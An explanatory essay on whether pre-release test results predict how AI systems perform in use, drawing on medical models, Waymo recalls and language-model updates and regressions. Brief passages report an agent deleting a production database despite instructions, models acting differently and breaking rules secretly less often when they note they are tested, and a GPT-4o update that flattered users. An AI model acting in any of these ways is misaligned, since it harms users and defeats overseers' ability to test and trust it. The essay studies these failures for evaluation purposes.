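A small release is most useful when reviewers check a large share of its outputs. Reviewers who check 40 cases a day need 20 days to check 800. In that time, a system that handles 2,000 cases a day would produce the 400 extra errors, but one that handles 200 a day would produce only 40 if the number of reviewers stayed the same. If the hospital cuts the number of reviewers in proportion to the number of cases, the remaining reviewers still see 2% of the outputs, and the same 400 extra errors occur before the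 alarm, only more slowly.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If a hospital runs a separate test each month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Keeping the yearly chance at about 5% would require reviewing roughly 1,450 cases a month instead of 800.

A running total can reveal a serious failure sooner. In the statistician E. S. Page's 1954 method, each error raises the total, each correct answer lowers it slightly, and the total never drops below zero. When the method is set to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, each error adds 0.69 and each correct answer subtracts 0.01. If the alarm sounds when the total passes 3, a system that suddenly gets half its cases wrong will trigger it after about ten reviewed cases. Detecting a rise to 2% still takes hundreds of cases.

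### Why feedback can mislead

These figures assume that reviewers can recognise an error immediately. If they notice only half the errors, they see the rate rise from 0.5% to 1% and need about 1,600 cases instead of 800. If errors take six months to come to light, the system handling 2,000 cases a day will process another 360,000 and make 3,600 extra errors before then. Quick review by an expert can shorten the delay, but the expert may miss the same tumour as the system.

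Complaints are an even weaker guide, because users cannot report an error they don't notice. A patient who takes a wrong dose suggested by a chatbot may blame the side effects on the illness. In 2025, Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's database of harmful events for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. A device with no reports may still make errors that nobody traces back to it.

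Users can even give a faulty model good ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter people and endorse their bad ideas. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and later said this had probably weakened the influences that limited flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Public criticism made the problem obvious, and OpenAI began restoring the old version within days. The episode shows the value of a quick reversal, but the company's own measure of user satisfaction had been misleading.

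A useful prediction also changes the data that engineers later use to check or retrain the model, as in the earlier example of nurses who save the patients a model flags. In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the size of this effect in a simulation based on records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American hospital systems. They varied how well treatment worked and how often doctors followed the model's advice. In each comparison, they set the models to detect 90% of the patients in danger.

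After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, so it gave more false alarms. Even without any retraining, a model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if its developers built it after the hospital had started using another model that predicted kidney injury. When the hospital used both models at once, each lowered the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These results are simulated, and the true effect depends on how doctors respond, but they give hospitals a good reason to record which patients received a prediction and what staff did about it.

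Later work found that monitoring can also fail in the opposite direction, by making a harmful model look accurate. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues described an example in 2025. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so doctors spare them the burden of radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond especially well to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the records appear to confirm the prediction. A monitor that checks only accuracy would never raise an alarm, so to detect the harm the hospital would have to compare patients' survival with and without the model.

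Monitoring only untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but Jean Feng and colleagues showed that it can produce false alarms, because untreated patients are mostly those the model rated as low-risk, and their mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more. They developed a method that tracks results among patients with similar characteristics. It works if the records include everything that influences both treatment and outcome, or if any remaining bias stays constant over time. Hospitals often cannot verify either condition.

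### Waymo's recalls

Driverless cars are better suited to monitoring than most medical AI, because a crash is usually obvious and the company can update every car remotely. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the remedy can be new software. Waymo's first recall followed two crashes in Phoenix in December 2023, when two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. The second car repeated the first one's mistake because copies of a system share its flaws, but Waymo could also fix every car with the same update. It updated its whole fleet by mid-January and then filed a recall covering 444 cars. It issued later recalls after one car hit a utility pole and others hit gates and chains.

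A more troubling fault appeared in 2025, when Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their warning lights flashing. A bystander's video from Atlanta prompted a federal investigation in October. In Austin, the school district used cameras on its buses to count illegal passes, and by 20 November it had found 19 since the school year began in August. None of these passes injured anyone, so they would not have appeared in the crash statistics that make up most of Waymo's published safety record.

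Waymo updated the software by 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The district had been recording about three violations every two weeks, so two weeks of normal bus service without one would have been fairly good evidence that the update had worked, but the district's cameras recorded further violations. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but the company did not agree, and the district could not force it to.

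In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, opened its own inquiry. Its preliminary report described a case that month in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly said no, and the car drove past.

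## Do results before release predict results in use?

Waymo tested its software extensively before release, but its cars still drove past stopped school buses. One such failure is weak evidence of how well tests predict results in general, since outsiders rarely hear of the faults that testing caught. A better check is to compare a system's score before release with its results afterwards. Researchers have done this mostly in medicine, because hospitals keep records that later show whether a prediction was right.

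### Epic's warning tools

Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, also supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes to warn staff. Epic reported that the first version, released in 2018, had an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an accuracy of 0.63. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model detected a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

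Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases by billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by relying on those orders without giving a useful warning.

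That model was a fairly simple statistical formula, and Epic released a replacement in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Epic's own tests had given accuracies of 0.83 to 0.86, and accuracies in the four systems were 0.82 to 0.92. This time the developer's figures were a good guide, perhaps partly because each health system had first adjusted the model using its own patients' records. The result excludes the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that began within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available.

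Even an accurate forecast of this score left out much of what a hospital needed to know. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of alarms were false. The alarm threshold needed to do this was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many patients or overwhelmed its nurses with alarms. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

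*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collects outside studies of Epic's models. The table shows the five models with more than one study. The sepsis figures are for the first version of that model.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Average in outside studies | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
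| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figure was about right for deterioration, slightly high for returns to hospital and much too high for the other three. Results also varied so much between sites that even a correct average would have been a poor forecast for a single hospital. The averages may be too low, because some of the lowest results came from unusual groups, such as 467 patients receiving antibiotics at home, and hospitals may be more likely to publish checks that find a problem. Still, none of the five averages was higher than Epic's figure.

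### When members of the public ask the questions

The largest gap appeared when ordinary people used the system themselves. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

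The models had the medical knowledge, but much of it did not help users. Users left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes misunderstood what users told them. In roughly two thirds of conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but it also mentioned wrong ones, and users often chose badly among them. Scores on medical examination questions did not predict how well people would do with a model, and neither did conversations in which another language model played the patient.

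These models are now old, and newer evidence is more encouraging, though none of it repeats the Oxford design exactly. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial published in March 2026, students with a language model chose the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. But medical students know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of suggestions. These students also worked from written cases in which someone had already collected the facts.

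A system can also rely less on the user by asking the questions itself. Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, had matched or outperformed primary care doctors in tests with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it with 100 real patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Reviewers compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors' without knowing which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, but judged the doctors' treatment plans more practical and better value.

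The tests with actors predicted AMIE's diagnostic skill fairly well, at least for these patients. The clinic had excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and patients needed good English and a computer. The doctors also received AMIE's list before each visit, which may have made their final diagnoses agree with it more often. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. By the failure-free formula, 100 conversations without a stop are still compatible with up to 3 in 100 needing one. The researchers scored AMIE's list rather than what patients concluded from it, so the study doesn't show whether AMIE would help patients alone at home make better decisions.

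### Benefits that lasted in real care

Breast cancer screening provides some of the best evidence that good test results can carry over into use. In 2019, researchers reported that a program for reading mammograms had done about as well on archived images as the average of 101 radiologists. Kristina Lång and colleagues in Sweden later tested a newer version in a trial of more than 100,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, the program marked suspicious areas and selected which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

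The final results, published in January 2026, showed that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, without more false alarms. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include tumours that the screening missed, were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial makes it unlikely that the program was missing many more dangerous cancers despite its good results.

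The evidence for language models in ordinary clinics is mixed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. A tool based on GPT-4o read clinicians' notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to read a red warning before continuing, but they could reject the advice. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

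The same model would have helped much less in a worse product. An earlier version required clinicians to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The benefit of the new version grew after Penda's managers began actively encouraging its use. No one could have predicted the effects of the product's design or the managers' encouragement by testing GPT-4o on its own.

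Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, had independent doctors judge errors from the written notes. A tool that reminds clinicians to write more down can improve the notes more than it improves care. Later, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

A later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at patients' health. It assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Independent doctors again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians,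 the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

The trial did not show that AI reduced treatment failure, although it could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, so reducing errors may have little effect on how many get better.

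The trial also shows how much results in use depend on the person receiving the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed only 20%, and the panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. About 4% of the warnings were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so following every warning would also have caused errors.

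Software development shows a similar gap between test scores and useful work. In 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tools of early 2025 did well on programming tests, but they made these programmers 19% slower. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but METR could not measure its size reliably because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. Measuring speed can also miss serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

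### What Microsoft's simulated cases leave out

In October 2026, Microsoft published much more impressive results from a simulation. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the system starts with little information and must decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop.

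EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and that a hospital study is planned. That study will involve several things the simulation leaves out:

- *Patients who get better without a diagnosis.* Journals print difficult cases with a confirmed answer. A system that suspects rare diseases will do well on these, but might order needless tests for people with ordinary headaches.
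- *Unreliable answers.* A simulated case file gives accurate information when asked. A real patient may forget a drug, misunderstand a question or be too embarrassed to answer.
- *What happens next.* A correct diagnosis helps only if a clinician accepts it and the patient gets suitable treatment. In Kenya, clinicians rejected much of the tool's good advice.
- *The help doctors normally have.* A generalist with a very puzzling patient would usually consult a specialist, so 36% probably understates how often a hospital would find the answer.

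Despite these omissions, Microsoft's 83% is a strong reason to run a hospital trial. A system that scored 20% would be a poor candidate for one. But the 83% is not an estimate of how many patients the system would diagnose correctly in a clinic, and still less of how many it would help.

### Why test scores mislead

Test questions can leak into training data. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), a paper by FDA staff, cites a study in which the scores of 51 models fell by 39.4% on average after researchers altered a well-known set of programming problems. Some of the new problems were also harder, so leakage cannot explain the whole drop. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on another popular programming test, SWE-bench Verified, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official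 solutions from memory. It also found that the marking rejected correct answers on many of the tasks that models still failed. Once most models solve nearly everything solvable on a test, small differences in their scores are very weak evidence of which will work better.

Even without leakage, results before release can differ from results in use because the mix of cases differs. In Michigan, the second version of Epic's sepsis alarm caught 60% of cases and wrongly sounded for 17% of other patients. At those rates, a test set of 500 patients with sepsis and 500 without would produce 300 correct alarms and 85 false ones, so 78% of alarms would be right. In a hospital where about 4% of patients have sepsis, only 13% would be right.

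Test cases may also be cleaner than real ones. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease had been very accurate on good photographs, but when nurses in Thailand began using it, it rejected 21% of their first 1,838 images as too poor to read, often because the rooms were badly lit. A later study of more than 7,000 Thai patients found that the software was about 95% accurate. The early tests had correctly predicted how well it would read usable images, but had not measured how often a busy clinic could produce them.

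Models with the same test score can also behave differently on other inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues' image models did on blurred images. The researchers call this problem *underspecification* and use an epidemic as an example. Suppose the number of infected people is growing by about 22% a day. Each person might be infecting three others over ten days, or 1.7 others over about three days. Both explanations fit the early figures equally well, but in the standard model of an epidemic, the first leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of 9%.

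Trained models have the same difficulty because many different settings of their internal numbers fit the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained models to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting numbers. The models performed almost equally on photographs from familiar types of camera, but differed much more on photographs from a type that was not in the training data. A clinic with that type of camera could get a good or a bad model. The ordinary test score would not help it tell which, but testing the models on images from its own camera would.

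Language models add a further problem because some can recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, found that models were less likely to break rules secretly when they wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested.

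A model that can tell it is being tested is more likely to change whether it obeys its instructions than how it calculates a dose, because it has little reason to calculate differently in real use. An ordinary X-ray classifier does not reason about its situation, so it does not have this problem. With language models, testers can reduce the problem by using real requests or the shadow deployment that the FDA describes, which give the model fewer clues that it is in a test.

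### Which tasks tests predict well

Tests have predicted results best where a system does a narrow job, receives the same kind of input before and after release, and gives a trained person a clear result. Mammography is the best example. Epic's deterioration tool and second sepsis model also performed about as their developer had said, although hospitals still had to find the right alarm level themselves. If the X-ray clinic's 299 tumour images come from its own scanner and patients, its test result should therefore be a useful guide to how many tumours the model will miss.

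Tests have predicted results in use much less well where the developer and the hospital defined success differently, as with the first sepsis model, or where an untrained user had to supply the facts and choose among the answers. Tests also provide little evidence about whether better advice will improve patients' health, which depends on what clinicians do with it and whether the patients would have recovered anyway. For driving, the evidence is mixed. Waymo's simulations and its record on the road both indicate that its cars avoid most serious crashes, but the company's testing did not prevent the school bus violations.

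This pattern comes from a small number of products, mostly in medicine, and researchers chose many of them because they were popular or already under suspicion. A better study would register the test scores of many products before release, along with the exact version, the domain of use and the definition of an error. Independent reviewers would apply the same definition to a random sample of real cases six months later. The study would have to include products that companies withdrew or changed, because leaving out the failures would make tests look more predictive than they are.

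Patel and colleagues' review is the closest study so far, but it covers one company's tools, relies on hospitals that happened to publish, and compares how well models rank patients instead of how often they make errors. The larger study would be expensive but practical. For a product that fails in 2% of cases, reviewing 1,500 cases would measure the failure rate to within about 0.7 percentage points, so studying 100 such products would take 150,000 reviews.

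Regulators could use the results to set a safety margin. Suppose the study found that nine in ten products failed no more than twice as often in use as in their tests. A regulator who wanted a failure rate below 1 in 100 in use could require a rate below 1 in 200 in the test. By the failure-free formula, the clinic would need 598 tumour images without a miss instead of 299. If some kinds of product failed ten times as often in use, the regulator would know to rely on supervised trials for those kinds instead.

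## How much of the evidence survives an update?

A test on 598 tumour images would give the clinic good evidence about one version of its X-ray model, but the vendor plans to replace that version within months. People who favour freezing the model assume almost none of the evidence applies to the replacement. Much of it must still apply for planned changes, such as those under a PCCP, and for licences that continue through minor updates. Either assumption can be right, depending on how sure an assessor can be that the new version is no worse.

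### Counting old miles towards a new version

Zhao and colleagues work this out for driverless cars. They write φ (the Greek letter phi) for the assessor's confidence, before the new version has driven anywhere, that its death rate is no higher than the old version's. In their example, the old version has already driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that it needed in the single-version calculation, with 90% starting confidence that it was a hundred times safer than people. The assessor now wants 95% confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers. (One sentence in the paper describes this limit as a hundred times safer than humans, but the calculation uses the human rate.)

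The method again uses the least favourable opinions that fit what the assessor has stated. These reduce to three possibilities, shown here for φ = 80%. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Possibility | Weight before any driving | Chance that the old version drives 69 million miles without a death | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are a hundred times safer than people | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
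| Both versions are just too dangerous | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| The old version is almost perfect and the new one is just too dangerous | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The new version is acceptable only in the top row, so the odds in its favour are 0.69 to 0.25, or about 2.8 to 1. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1. With p for the human death rate and g for a hundredth of it, the new version must drive

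n = ln(19 / 2.8) / (p − g) ≈ 177 million miles

without a death. Zhao and colleagues give this as around 170 million. The table shows how quickly the requirement grows as φ falls. The 95% row comes from their formula, and the others are their results.

| φ | Fatality-free miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 95% | About 73 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

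At the pace of Waymo's fleet in March 2026, driving 19 million miles would take less than five weeks, and driving 170 million would take about ten months. A company that updates its cars every two months could therefore finish the required miles before the next update if its assessors were 99% sure of each update, but not if they were 80% sure.

### Why a doubtful update seems to need more miles than a new car

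The 170 million miles are surprising because an assessor who ignored the old version and treated the new one as a new car would need only 69 million. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two calculations start from different beliefs. The 69 million miles assume 90% confidence that the new version is a hundred times safer than people. In the two-version calculation, the assessor assumes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. In the worst case, this supports just 70% confidence that it meets the goal (top row of the first table).

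An assessor who started at 70% with no old record would need 194 million miles, so the old record saves only about 17 million. By the same formula, relying on the old version takes fewer miles than a fresh start at 90% only if φ is above about 95%. Zhao and colleagues add that discarding knowledge may be unwise, though comparing the results with and without it can be informative.

A longer record for the old version would not solve the problem. With φ at 80%, the new version must still drive 161 million miles even if the old version has the most helpful record, about 360 million miles. A record longer than that raises the requirement again, because it suggests that the old version was almost perfect and would be hard to match. Old miles can rule out the possibility that both versions are dangerous, but not the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it worse.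 With φ at 99%, however, about 93 million old miles would be enough to accept the new version without any new driving.

In the extreme case in the bottom row of the first table, an update makes a car about ten million times more likely to kill someone on a given mile. An assessor who could rule out such a jump could learn more from the old record. But ruling it out requires evidence about the update itself, since one bad change can disable a car's brakes.

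*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car whose software stays the same while the season changes. In its example, 14% of driving situations are difficult in winter and 9% in summer, which the paper takes as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor also starts with 80% confidence that the car meets its goal in each season, so confidence in the car's summer performance does not depend entirely on the comparison with winter.

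In the paper's illustrative example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter driving cannot remove the 10% doubt about summer. The paper leaves software updates to future work, and they are likely to be harder. Weather records can show that summer has fewer wet roads, but no comparable record shows how retraining has changed a model.

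### Better on average, worse on some cases

Suppose testers run two versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one gets 940 right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| **Old version wrong** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **Total** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The update fixed 70 cases and caused 30 regressions, so half of the new version's errors are ones the old version did not make. The two accuracy figures alone are compatible with any number of regressions from 0 to 60.

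Researchers report the regression rate either as a share of all cases, which here is 3% for the 30 regressions, or as a share of the cases the old version got right, which is 3.3%. The difference is small here but much larger when the old version got many cases wrong.

The regression rate also limits how much evidence carries over. The new version's failure probability cannot exceed the old version's plus the share of all cases that regress. If the old version fails on at most 1% of cases and at most 0.1% regress, the new version fails on at most 1.1%. However, by the failure-free formula, showing that fewer than 1 case in 1,000 regresses takes 2,995 cases without a regression. An assessor who knows nothing else about the update would need only 299 failure-free cases to show directly that the new version fails on fewer than 1 in 100.

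### How often updates cause regressions

The most careful measurements of recent commercial models come from *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Xu and Wu asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate was at least 20 percentage points lower than an older model's and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

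| Update | Kind of question | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
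| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both improvements and regressions. To check that these were not due to chance, Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, which then found essentially no reliable changes. They chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so the rates are probably higher than they would be on easy everyday requests.

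Whether a change counts as a regression can depend on who or what uses the answers. The 3.9-point drop in instruction following shrank to 0.04 points when the grading program ignored small formatting errors. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

Xu and Wu also checked how well a single benchmark run detects regressions, by picking one answer per question from each model. Across all their comparisons, which also included a direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, there were 202 reliable regressions. The single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of them, and in another 88 cases that were not reliable regressions. A company that relied on one run would miss more than half of the reliable regressions, and half of those it flagged would be doubtful or false.

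Older open models regressed at similar rates even when their average scores hardly moved. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained two generations of Meta's Llama model to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. The first generation got 72.7% right and the second 72.9%, yet 10.3% of all cases went from right to wrong. Slightly more went from wrong to right, so a buyer looking only at the average would have seen almost no change.

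Regressions can also come from parts of a product other than the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes the effects of replacing the search tool that finds passages for a language model to read. With one new tool, the search no longer found a useful passage for 143 questions. The model had answered 24 of these correctly before the change and got all 24 wrong after it. It had already been getting the other 119 wrong, so losing the passages did no further harm.

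Going back to the old version can cause regressions too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of language models that judge search results, reports that returning to an older model can break more cases than the upgrade did. In the worked example, a reversal would repair 30 cases and break 70. Reverting quickly still makes sense if the 30 failures are dangerous, but people who have come to rely on the other 70 cases will notice that they no longer work.

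### Ways to reduce regressions

Developers can train a new model to keep more of the old one's correct answers. Echterhoff and colleagues do this with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the new model. During training, they push the adapted model's next-word probabilities towards those of the ordinary new version when its prediction is correct, and towards those of the old version when it is wrong. On the task above, this cut regressions from 10.3% of cases to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%.

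The method worked best when the old and new versions were about equally accurate, and did badly when the old version was much less accurate. Microsoft's small Phi 1 model solved only 3.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its successor solved 30%. Training the successor to resemble Phi 1 removed just 2% of the regressions and lowered the successor's accuracy to 27%. The researchers also warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases.

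Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, study image classifiers that must learn new categories. Adding categories narrows the margins between the old ones, so the updated model may misclassify an image that the old model classified correctly (a regression). During training, they add a bonus to the new categories' scores, which forces the model to recognise the old categories by a wider margin, and they remove the bonus afterwards. They also train the model to imitate the old version where it was right and, to protect accuracy on the new categories, a separate model trained on all the categories. On a standard set of images, regressions fell from 9.15% to about 6%. Of the method's two variants, the one with slightly fewer regressions made more errors overall, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy for consistency.

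Both methods reduce regressions by roughly a third to two fifths in these examples. Too many remain for an assessor to assume the old evidence still holds. The methods also require access to the model's training, which a hospital or a company renting a model does not have.

A user could instead keep both versions and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether those cases can be identified. They compared six pairs of open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, and found that no warning sign worked best everywhere. The new model's confidence was the best sign for multiple choice, but on harder mathematics and programming, measuring how differently the two versions rated the same answer often helped.

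Regressions on multiple-choice questions also overlapped only partly with the cases that were difficult for the old version, and the overlap was much weaker in mathematics and programming. A tester who rechecks only the cases where the old version had low confidence would therefore miss many regressions.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. For one pair of models on programming problems, this caught 29% of the regressions and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. In their other examples it gave no clear gain, because the old model also got some answers wrong that the new one had got right. They chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so the method will probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

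Once a provider shuts down an old model, companies that rent it can no longer fall back on it or run it beside the new one to check for regressions. *When the Model Retires* (2026) notes that OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o1, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and that Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026. A buyer should save the old version's answers to a large set of real cases before the shutdown.

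### When GPT-4 seemed to get worse

The best-known dispute about an updated model concerns GPT-4. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the versions that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

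Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, found no evidence that the model had lost any ability. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains their main objection, which was that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so the March version scored higher. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the decline disappeared. Neither version seemed to be working out the answer, and the update had only changed the model's usual guess.

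The programming test had a similar problem. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and Chen and colleagues counted code with these marks as unable to run, without checking whether the program inside was correct. They later added numbers that were not prime to the prime-number test and still measured a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

The critics were right that the first test could not show a loss of mathematical ability. But a company's product that ran GPT-4's code directly would still have stopped working in June, even if the model had lost no ability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that a change in behaviour can hurt users much as a loss of ability does. OpenAI also accepted that an update could make the model worse at some tasks while most measures improved, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can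 Get Worse over Time*.

The episode shows a risk in regression tests as well as in updates. A model that had started to call every shadow a tumour would get a perfect score on a test that contained only tumour images.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users, described in the section on early release, shows how a harmful change can get through testing. *Perils of presence* (Franzen, 2025) reports that OpenAI began the update on 24 April 2025, finished it the next day and began reversing it five days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

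OpenAI later explained that its tests before release, including those of the model's behaviour, had generally looked good, and so had the small user trial. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on the release specifically measured flattery. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, said the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial outweigh the testers' impressions.

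The old version's good results on mathematics, coding and safety may well have carried over, but they gave no assurance about the quality that changed, because nobody had measured it. An estimate of φ from a set of tests applies only to what those tests measure.

OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026. Xu and Wu cite a public statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said that before launching GPT-5.6 Sol the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases in which some people's usage was substantially higher.

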